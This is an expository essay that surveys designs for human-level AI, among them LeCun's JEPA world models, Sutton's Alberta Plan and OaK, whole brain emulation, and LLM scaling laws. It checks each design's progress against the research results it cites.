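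People also did much of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three photographs showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Assran and colleagues give the planning settings for one comparison, in which the program looked only one movement ahead and each movement was limited to about 13 centimetres. The program worked out these small movements, but the researchers chose the stages of the task, which LeCun's design leaves to the configurator and the upper levels of the world model.

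The same comparison tested LeCun's argument against generating video. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, took four minutes to choose each movement, so picking up and placing one object took more than an hour. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement, or about five minutes in all. V-JEPA 2 placed the cup in 8 of 10 trials and Cosmos in none, though the two tied at grasping the box. This is good evidence that predicting summaries takes less computation than generating video, but weaker evidence that the predictions are better, because Assran and colleagues had to adapt Cosmos to robot control and Cosmos had only a tenth as many movements to choose from as V-JEPA 2.

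The model was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of the picture, so the model had to infer from the image alone which way a command would move the arm. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all the experiments. In one check, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres as best. An error like that does little harm if the robot can take a new image and correct itself, but it would add up over a long plan made in advance. Long plans are also harder to search, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

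### World models of 2026

Lorenzo Mur-Labadia and colleagues followed V-JEPA 2 with V-JEPA 2.1, which concentrates on dense features, meaning useful descriptions of each small region of a picture as well as the whole. *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to simplify training on video. *JEPA Dots* (November 2026) uses language to guide a robot, whereas V-JEPA 2 needed photographs.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, went back to the problem of collapse. The moving copy that V-JEPA 2 relies on works in practice, but they point out that nobody fully understands why. An earlier model that avoided the trick needed a training formula with seven terms, and researchers had to balance them against one another. LeWorldModel needs two:

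training error = ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖² + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far the summaries are from forming a round, bell-shaped cloud. Checking the cloud's shape directly in 192 dimensions would be very hard, so the program projects it onto 1,024 random lines and checks how close each projection is to a bell curve. A theorem from 1936 guarantees that if the projections onto all possible lines have the right shape, so does the whole cloud. Collapsed summaries would all land on one point, which is far from a bell curve, so the penalty would be high. The number λ sets the penalty's weight and is the only setting that needs much tuning.

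LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and can be trained on one graphics processor in a few hours. It finished a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained image encoder. It did better than that model at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at steering a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse at moving a cube and also did worse on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple scene has too little variety for the model's representations to fill 192 dimensions. All four tasks were simulations, and the plans were short.

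Longer plans needed the hierarchy. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, stacked further levels on top of LeWorldModel and trained them all together. Each level predicted twice as far ahead per step as the one below. In their hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to find its way through a maze using camera images. It reached the goal in 18 per cent of trials with one level, 39 per cent with two, 73 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four. The three-level version also used less computing to plan than the single-level version.

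Part of the gain came from dividing the journey into stages, and part from the summaries themselves. In the bottom level's summaries, nearly every place in the maze is about equally far from the goal, so distance doesn't help a planner choose a direction until it is almost there. In the upper levels' summaries, the distance grows steadily along the corridors. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as a hierarchy that Zhang and colleagues trained with one kind of summary shared by all levels.

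The upper levels kept the ant's position and lost the pose of its legs, much as LeCun had predicted in 2022. This happened only where some things in the scene change much faster than others. In the two simulated object-handling tasks, the upper levels discarded little, and the new kinds of summary helped less or not at all. Adding a third level worsened performance on the block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly.

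Training on real video revealed another kind of failure. When Zhang and colleagues used recordings of robot arms in many different rooms, the encoder's summaries captured the room, which is easy to predict because it stays still, and left out the arm. The summaries differed from one another, as the rule against collapse requires, but they were useless for control. The researchers fixed this by adding a training task in which the network infers the robot's movement from two successive summaries. With that addition, planning with two levels worked better than planning with one. But they only compared the planned paths with those human operators had taken, and they name a test on a physical robot as a next step. Their result partly answers the first question on LeCun's 2022 list. People can build the hierarchy and train it on video, as long as the video comes with a record of the robot's movements,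 which most video lacks.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), based in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* remarked that it had neither a product nor a research result. The closest it had to either was VL-JEPA, a model that connects images with language, which LeCun and some of his future staff had published in December 2025. VL-JEPA roughly matched somewhat larger models at understanding images while doing about a third of the work to produce its output.

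AMI wants to build a "universal world model" as the basis of a generally intelligent system, but The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported no definite date for even a first model. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says that it is not a typical AI start-up because it "starts with fundamental research" and cannot release a product in three months. The company plans to publish code and has a partnership with Nabla, a digital health company that LeBrun co-founded.

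In September, Michael Rabbat, who runs AMI's work on world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. H-JEPA appeared the next month. All five of its researchers list AMI as an employer or affiliation, and its code is public. By December 2026, AMI had therefore shown research at the scale of simulated mazes, but no product.

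### Module by module

In the table below, "specified" means that LeCun's paper describes a mechanism but the planners by Assran, Maes, Zhang and their colleagues do not use it. The table covers only JEPAs, though some systems with other designs have critics or fast reactive networks.

| Module | Status in December 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Shown in a narrow setting | Encoders that support planning from one camera |
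| World model, one level | Shown in a narrow setting | Table-top robot arms and simulations |
| World model, several levels | Shown in a narrow setting | Simulations and recorded robot video |
| World model, several possible futures | Specified | The planners predict one future for each plan |
| Intrinsic cost | Specified | Distance from a goal picture takes its place |
| Critic | Specified | Nothing in these planners |
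| Short-term memory | Specified | A short run of recent frames takes its place |
| Actor, planning | Shown in a narrow setting | Search over movements toward a goal picture |
| Actor, fast reactions | Specified | Nothing in these planners |
| Configurator | Not yet built | People choose the task and set up the model |

The parts of the design that have not been built tend to be those LeCun's paper covers least. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside reading of the design, noted that more than half of the paper is about the world model. LeCun writes much less about the configurator. He says what it should do and suggests how it might adjust the other modules, but he leaves open how it could learn to divide a complex task into subgoals, which is arguably one of the hardest things an intelligent machine has to do.

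LeCun acknowledged the gap unprompted, calling the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. He described world models in the most detail because he thought that designing and training them was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI for the next few decades. H-JEPA gives his position some support, because its upper levels produce subgoals that nobody wrote by hand, although these subgoals are only steps toward an image that a person chose.

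The intrinsic cost is less finished than its description suggests. LeCun wants fixed rules that respond to things like a nearby person's joy or pain. The rules would have to detect these from the state, which is a list of numbers. The encoder learns what those numbers mean, and their meaning may change with further training. A rule about battery level avoids this problem because a gauge measures the charge directly, but no comparable gauge exists for pain.

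The first of the six tests requires a mechanism for every ability. LeCun's design describes one for the world model, but for much of the rest it specifies only what the parts should do. The parts built so far may also be hard to extend, as Laird and Wray warned about partial prototypes in general. For example, V-JEPA 2 planned with a frozen encoder, whereas LeCun's configurator is supposed to readjust perception for every new task.

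## How far have the rival designs got?

LeCun's machine would learn mostly by watching. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award, wants one that learns by acting and collecting rewards. Other researchers want to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, which might let engineers reproduce intelligence without first explaining it. Sutton's group and the brain-copying researchers have both published roadmaps, so we can check how far each has come.

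### The Alberta Plan

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. DeepMind's Atari player learned this way, with the game score as its reward. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, proposed twelve steps toward an agent that would keep learning throughout its life in a world far more complicated than itself. They described it as a plan for the next five to ten years.

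The agent learns only from its observations, actions and rewards, without labelled data or access to the inner workings of its world. On every time step it acts, learns from what has just happened and does a little planning, with no separate training period. By contrast, developers usually train a language model, freeze its parameters and then release it.

The agent has four parts. Perception condenses its past experience into a state. The policy, value function and transition model play much the same roles as LeCun's actor, critic and world model, except that this agent is designed to maximize reward rather than minimize cost. Sutton and colleagues thought perception was perhaps the part they understood least. Programmers can design a state by hand, for example by using the last four frames of an Atari game, but how an agent should learn to build its own is an open question.

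Steps 1 and 2 are about learning that never stops. In step 1 the agent predicts a number from inputs that people have chosen, and corrects itself after each example:

w[i] ← w[i] + α[i] × (right answer − prediction) × x[i]

Here x[i] is one of the inputs, w[i] is the weight the agent gives it, and α[i] is the step size, which sets how much a single error can change that weight. Engineers usually choose one step size for the whole network. Sutton and colleagues want the agent to learn a separate one for each weight. An agent that predicts ice cream sales from the temperature and the winning lottery numbers should keep adjusting the weight on temperature but hardly change the weights on the lottery numbers, which match sales only by chance. In step 2 the agent also has to create new inputs, called features, by combining old ones, and discard those that turn out to be useless.

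Step 3 moves from separate examples to a continuous stream of experience, and step 4 from predicting to choosing actions. Steps 5 and 6 deal with tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward. Step 7 adds planning. Step 8 combines all this in a first prototype, whose model predicts only one time step ahead. Step 9 covers how to choose which possibilities to think through first. The second prototype, at step 10, plans in larger units, and the third, at step 11, keeps revising those units. In step 12, an agent helps a person or another agent to think.

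Sutton and colleagues chose this order to meet each hard problem early, in the simplest setting where it arises. They warned that nobody can be sure which abilities a complete system needs until someone has built one, so researchers have to work on the parts and the whole at the same time.

### OaK

Sutton has since developed step 11 into a design for the whole agent, called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives his outline, in which every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions.

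An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking toward the door until you reach it. The agent's knowledge is what it learns about where each option leads. Options let the agent plan in large steps, as the upper levels of LeCun's stacked JEPAs are meant to do.

The agent has to find its options by itself. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a video that Sutton showed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which a baby moves from one toy to the next. The announcement of an OaK talk by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five stages that fit the scene well:

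1. The baby forms a new feature, such as a detector for the sound of a rattle.
2. It sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns to solve the problem, by shaking the rattle until it sounds.
4. It learns a model of the solution, including how long it takes and what happens afterwards.
5. It uses the model in its plans, perhaps to get a parent's attention.

The agent can build further features on top of the new ones, so its abstractions can keep growing as long as it has the computing power. It also keeps checking which abstractions are useful. If an option's model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes the option and tries another.

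Sutton told his MIT audience that the core of such a system might fit on five pages of code. A design that short depends heavily on a few learning rules, some of which are missing. The blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 talk list eight jobs that OaK has to do in parallel, with Sutton's labels for progress on them. The labels range from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Another label covers work that would be finished if researchers could do continual deep learning, which means training a many-layered network indefinitely as its data change.

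### Why networks stop learning

A network that trains for a long time on changing data may overwrite old lessons with new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also become worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues measured the second problem in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*.

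The researchers first gave a network thousands of small tasks in a row. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images to learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. On the early ones, the network classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as badly as a linear model with no hidden layers, or worse. The researchers tried many settings, which changed when the decline began but seldom prevented it.

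In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old ones. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The first network did better initially, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds of object, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant, like the one in the H-JEPA maze, learned to walk using a popular algorithm called PPO. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million time steps, the ant adapted worse each time. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for only about 3 million steps before collapsing, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every trial. The data the network learned from still changed, because the ant's own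 behaviour was changing.

Dohare and colleagues examined the networks to find the causes. Before training, developers give the weights small random values so that different units respond to different things. Long training reduces this variety. Some units become dormant and output almost nothing, whatever the input. In many networks, the training signal cannot pass through a unit whose output is stuck at zero, so the unit cannot recover. Other units duplicate one another. Weights also often grow, so a correction of the same size changes them proportionally less.

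The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, puts some of the variety back. The algorithm scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Now and then it replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb what the network has already learned, and the algorithm does not replace it until it has had time to become useful. In the 100-object test, replacing one of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. Shrinking the weights a little at every step also helped in many cases, while several standard techniques, including the widely used Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

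These networks were small, and the researchers said that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, made a start with models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models studied eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its errors fell. For most of the models, the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually more training made it harder. The decline began after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

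T = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. By this formula, doubling a model's size lets it train on about 77 per cent more tokens before the decline begins. A model with a billion parameters would reach that point after roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. One with 100 billion would reach it after about 80 trillion, more than twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported using for its Qwen3 models in 2025, though a model that size is 300 times larger than any in the experiment. Loss of plasticity may therefore do little harm to the largest models in ordinary training, but an agent that has to learn for life would eventually meet the problem.

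Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspected that abrupt task switches in earlier experiments had exaggerated the loss of plasticity. Much real change is gradual. "Sick", for example, has come to mean "cool" without losing the meaning "ill". When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next, the networks lost much less plasticity. But abrupt change can't be the only cause, because plasticity also declined in three small models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages.

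### Progress on the twelve steps

Researchers have several algorithms for step 1, and the best known, Sutton's IDBD, dates from 1992. In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab and extended IDBD to networks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in their tests the new version learned the real pattern in noisy data, while ordinary training also learned the noise.

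Sutton says Step 2 is unfinished. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called continual deep learning almost the most important step because it "unlocks everything else". He hopes to achieve it in the next couple of years by combining separate step sizes with continual backpropagation. Javed doubts that engineers could just add these methods to an existing language model, because the methods learn how to learn while the network acquires its knowledge. The network would therefore have to train with them from the beginning.

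Some of the later steps have worked in small demonstrations. By 2022 Sutton and other colleagues had algorithms for learning and planning with average reward, and had demonstrated step 10's sequence of subtask, option, model and plan in simple grid worlds. But at MIT in May 2026 Sutton said he could not show OaK working at large scale, mainly because reliable continual learning did not exist yet. In 2022 he and his co-authors allowed five to ten years, which end between 2027 and 2032, so the plan is not late. It is still mostly a roadmap, with a theory of what the agent should do and working versions of some parts.

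Sutton understates what others have done. He told Sequoia Capital that no program in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find an odd counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them in 2019, and V-JEPA 2 did the same with a robot arm. Javed's narrower claim, that no program had done this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend, although the upper levels of H-JEPA come close.

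Oak Lab also wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible today, since keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more than that. Sutton reckons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that ran on 2,000 watts now could get down to 20 watts by then. Nobody has yet shown an agent that does this on 2,000 watts.

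### Copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for copying a brain, drawn up after a workshop at Oxford University. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces only some properties of a system, from an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant ones. A programmer can write an emulator that runs an old console game without knowing how the game works. Similarly, someone who knew every relevant part of a brain, every connection, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours could in principle emulate the brain without understanding how it thinks.

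The first of the roadmap's three main requirements is scanning. Technicians would have to preserve a brain, slice it and photograph every slice finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across. Most of the workshop's experts settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which gives 800 trillion points per cubic millimetre. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at one byte per point the scan would fill about a billion terabytes.

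The second requirement is interpretation. Software would have to correct distortions in the images, trace each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses where neurons connect, identify cell types and estimate the strength of each connection. The third is simulation, which needs good mathematical models of all these parts and a computer large and fast enough to run them. It also needs a simulated body and surroundings, because a brain without them would have nothing to sense or control.

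Brain emulation may be infeasible unless there is a level of detail below which the details stop mattering. A console emulator, for example, can track the bits in the machine's memory and ignore the electrons. For brains, most of the experts guessed that the right level was between a network of simple firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this and other uncertainties, along with experiments to reduce them, because they wanted a "falsifiable design". Their proposal is better than LeCun's or Sutton's in this respect.

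The proposed milestones for brain emulation run from a worm to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. The emulated insect or snail would have to be able to learn. Researchers could also train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the copy remembered its training.

### From the worm to the mouse

| Animal | Neurons in the nervous system or brain | Multiple of the row above | Wiring mapped by December 2026 |
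|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | – | All, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 460 | Whole brain, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 500 | A cubic millimetre, about 1/500 of the brain |
| Cat | About 1 billion | 14 | No comparable map |
| Human | About 86 billion | 86 | Small fragments |

It took 38 years to get from mapping the worm's wiring to mapping the fly's, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Neuron counts also understate the difficulty of emulating a brain, because a wiring diagram does not give the strength of every signal. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that researchers had mapped the worm's wiring but lacked detailed measurements of how its neurons behaved. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton University stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded which others responded. The responses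 differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, which a scan of the wiring alone would miss.

Work on the fly has got further. The FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain in October 2024, with about 50 million synapses. A year later another team released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which serves some of the same purposes as a spinal cord, with about 166,000 neurons in all. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and took the connections from the map. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that help start feeding in real flies. The model did not learn, and unlike a living fly's neurons, its neurons were silent unless stimulated.

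Simulated fly bodies were developed separately from models of the fly's wiring. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Janelia Research Campus published a detailed virtual fly that walks and flies in simulated physics. Its controller was an artificial neural network trained to imitate recorded flies, and no part of it was based on a fly's wiring. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model based on the real wiring to another virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But only a few of the model's output neurons steered the body, and they did so through movement routines built or trained beforehand. This is well short of the insect milestone, which requires learning and the full chain of control from senses to muscles.

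For the mouse, the best evidence comes from the MICrONS project, which published its map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex in April 2025. The mapped tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with activity in the same tissue. The dataset is therefore a good test case for interpreting wiring, but it is not a working copy of any part of the mouse's brain.

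### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The simulation had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, compared with the team's estimate of about 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses for a cat's cortex. A later count found only about 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex. The simulation ran on a supercomputer called Dawn, which had 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. IBM described it as "near real-time" in a press release, although it ran at least a hundred times slower than a living brain.

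The simulation reached this size by keeping its neurons simple. It represented each one as a single point, with a few equations that determined when it fired. A real neuron has branches that process signals before they reach the cell body, and many kinds of channel that control the flow of charged particles through its membrane. The simulated synapses were also simple, though their strength could change with the timing of the signals passing through them.

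Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and copied it to journalists. He called the announcement a hoax and said the simulation did not approach the complexity of an ant's brain, let alone a cat's. In his view, anyone with enough processors could connect a huge number of points. IBM stood by its work. Markram's own rival project had simulated about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in much finer detail, also on an IBM computer.

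Markram was right that the simulation had nothing like a cat's intelligence. It had no body, and the team did not report that it could hunt, find its way around or learn a task. The team claimed only that it exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, which was true, and the work won a Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing. The confusion came from treating scale as a measure of similarity to a cat.

Missing detail was only part of the reason IBM's simulation fell short. The units in a language model are even simpler than IBM's neurons, yet a trained language model can do a great deal. In November 2025, a team including researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex of about 9 million neurons. These neurons had branches, unlike IBM's, but the simulation still did not behave like a mouse.

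Modha's team ran a second simulation, with 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, and assigned its connections by a random rule. Its component count matched a cat's cortex as well as the first simulation's did. The 2024 fly model had less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the larger IBM simulation, but its connections came from a real fly, and it could predict which cells help a fly begin to eat.

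## Does making language models bigger count as a design?

LeCun's and Sutton's designs remain unfinished, but several companies already sell large language models, and each year's models have done things that the previous year's could not. Many researchers at those companies expect to reach human level by continuing in much the same way. If they are right, their method of building models is already a design for human-level AI.

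### The recipe

Developers first pretrain the network to predict text, then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a maths problem or a piece of software, a program marks each result, and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. Engineers then put the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, carries out its actions and stores its notes. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from 2026, describes the laboratories' bet that a model will pick up general skills from practising on millions of checkable tasks, such as working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite its own mistakes.

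The recipe contains no theory of intelligence, so its supporters rely on its record, much as Smeaton relied on his test engine. The recipe does well on most of the six tests for a design. Companies have so far been able to pay for it, small versions work, larger ones work better, and no system built to LeCun's or Sutton's plans can yet write a decent essay or a working program. It does badly on mechanism, because a developer can explain how training rewards correct proofs but only partly what changes inside the network as it gets better at finding them.

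The idea that ordinary methods might be enough is older than ChatGPT. In November 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described "prosaic" AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that people would build one. He argued that researchers could already write code that might learn superhuman behaviour if run with enough computing power and the right settings. He expected such a system to learn from rewards, and his sketch did not mention pretraining on text.

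In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gave a historical reason to take this seriously. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power had proved the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in what they know about chess or speech. That helps for a while, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, which for Sutton meant search and learning, eventually outperform the hand-built ones.

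Sutton himself is unconvinced by LLMs, although people often cite his essay in support of them. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he estimated that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. They learn from what people have written down, not from their own experience.

### What the scaling law predicts

Part of the improvement from scale is predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their errors:

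L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average penalty per token at the end of pretraining. The penalty is −log *p*, as before, using natural logarithms. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "I had lunch with". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

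The constants in the paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results by reading the colours of the dots in a chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the last term by about 13 per cent. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

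DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For these numbers, the formula gives a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, for a total loss of 2.000. Most of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would make better use of the same computing power. They built one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075, for a total loss of 1.974, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

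This prediction was made in advance, on a project where a mistake would have been expensive. The resulting rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, has also held up when checked. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15 per cent in the models' recorded sizes made no meaningful difference to the rule, and called it a "practical scaling blueprint".

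That is a fair name, since a competent team can use the rule to choose a model's size and estimate its loss before paying for the training. But they can estimate only the loss. At a loss of 2.000, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5 per cent, and at 1.974 it gives 13.9 per cent. Nobody could have worked out from those two losses that Chinchilla would answer 67.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher. If a laboratory used a hundred times as much computing power as Chinchilla, divided sensibly between size and data, the rule predicts a loss of about 1.886, but no formula converts that loss into a list of abilities.

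*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes several cases where improvement is not smooth. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. On some tasks larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning and tools behind much of the recent progress.

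Making models bigger is therefore a design for a better text predictor. The expectation that it will also lead to human-level AI is an extrapolation. This kind of extrapolation has a good record, but it gives no way to calculate at what size the missing abilities will appear.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun has argued that the method must eventually fail because an LLM writes one token at a time. His argument assumes that each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n. If *e* is 0.01, a 100-token answer has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 4 in 100,000. Better training can reduce *e*, but halving it only roughly doubles the length an answer can reach with the same chance of being correct.

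The arithmetic is correct, and LeCun has been open about its main condition. His slides for a New York University seminar, as quoted by PPC Land, include the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula also assumes a constant error rate and, more importantly, that the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of getting back on track at each step. In a long answer, the chance that it is on track at any given step settles at r/(r + e). With *e* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.2, that chance is 95 per cent, whether the answer takes a thousand steps or a million. LeCun's formula gives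 the chance of making no mistakes at all, which is a much stricter standard than finishing with a correct answer, because a model can correct mistakes along the way.

Early LLMs had trouble recovering from their own mistakes. A contributor to the debate in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* gives the example of chess. Chess books seldom contain absurd blunders, so a model that made one had few examples of how to respond. It continued as if the move had been sound, and its play made less and less sense. The contributor thought the solution would be a huge collection of models' mistakes with corrections written by people.

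Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides something similar without the people. The model trains on its own attempts, and an attempt still earns the reward if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. In May 2025, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) described models that already revised an earlier interpretation partway through an answer. Tools also help, because when a compiler or proof checker rejects a bad step, the model can try again before later steps depend on it.

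The longest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of an irreparable error, the proof would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct.

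This means that LeCun's formula poorly describes a model working with a good checker. It does not mean that Claude rarely makes mistakes, because Lean would have rejected faulty lines however many there were, and Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, by his own account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Legal briefs and business plans have no equivalent of Lean, so the model has to detect its own mistakes, and *r* may be much lower. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length to see which formula fits better, but has not reported results. Until someone does this for tasks without a checker, the argument still has some force for those tasks.

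### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun's other well-known objection is that text carries too little information for a machine to learn how the world works. He makes the point by comparing an LLM's training text with what a child has seen by the age of four. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies out an early version of the sum:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

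LeCun compared this with an LLM trained on 10^13 tokens. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had taken in more than 50 times as much data. By 2026 he was instead comparing the child's vision with all the text on the internet, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his figures as roughly 10^14 bytes for each.

The child no longer has the lead, and different assumptions can shift the result in either direction. The new figure for the child assumes that each fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten. Other estimates put the traffic in the optic nerves at between 1 million and 10 million bits per second, or between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes over the four years. The 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3 come to about 7 × 10^13 bytes. Depending on the rate assumed for the nerves, the child has seen anything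 from a tenth as much data as Qwen3 to 16 times as much.

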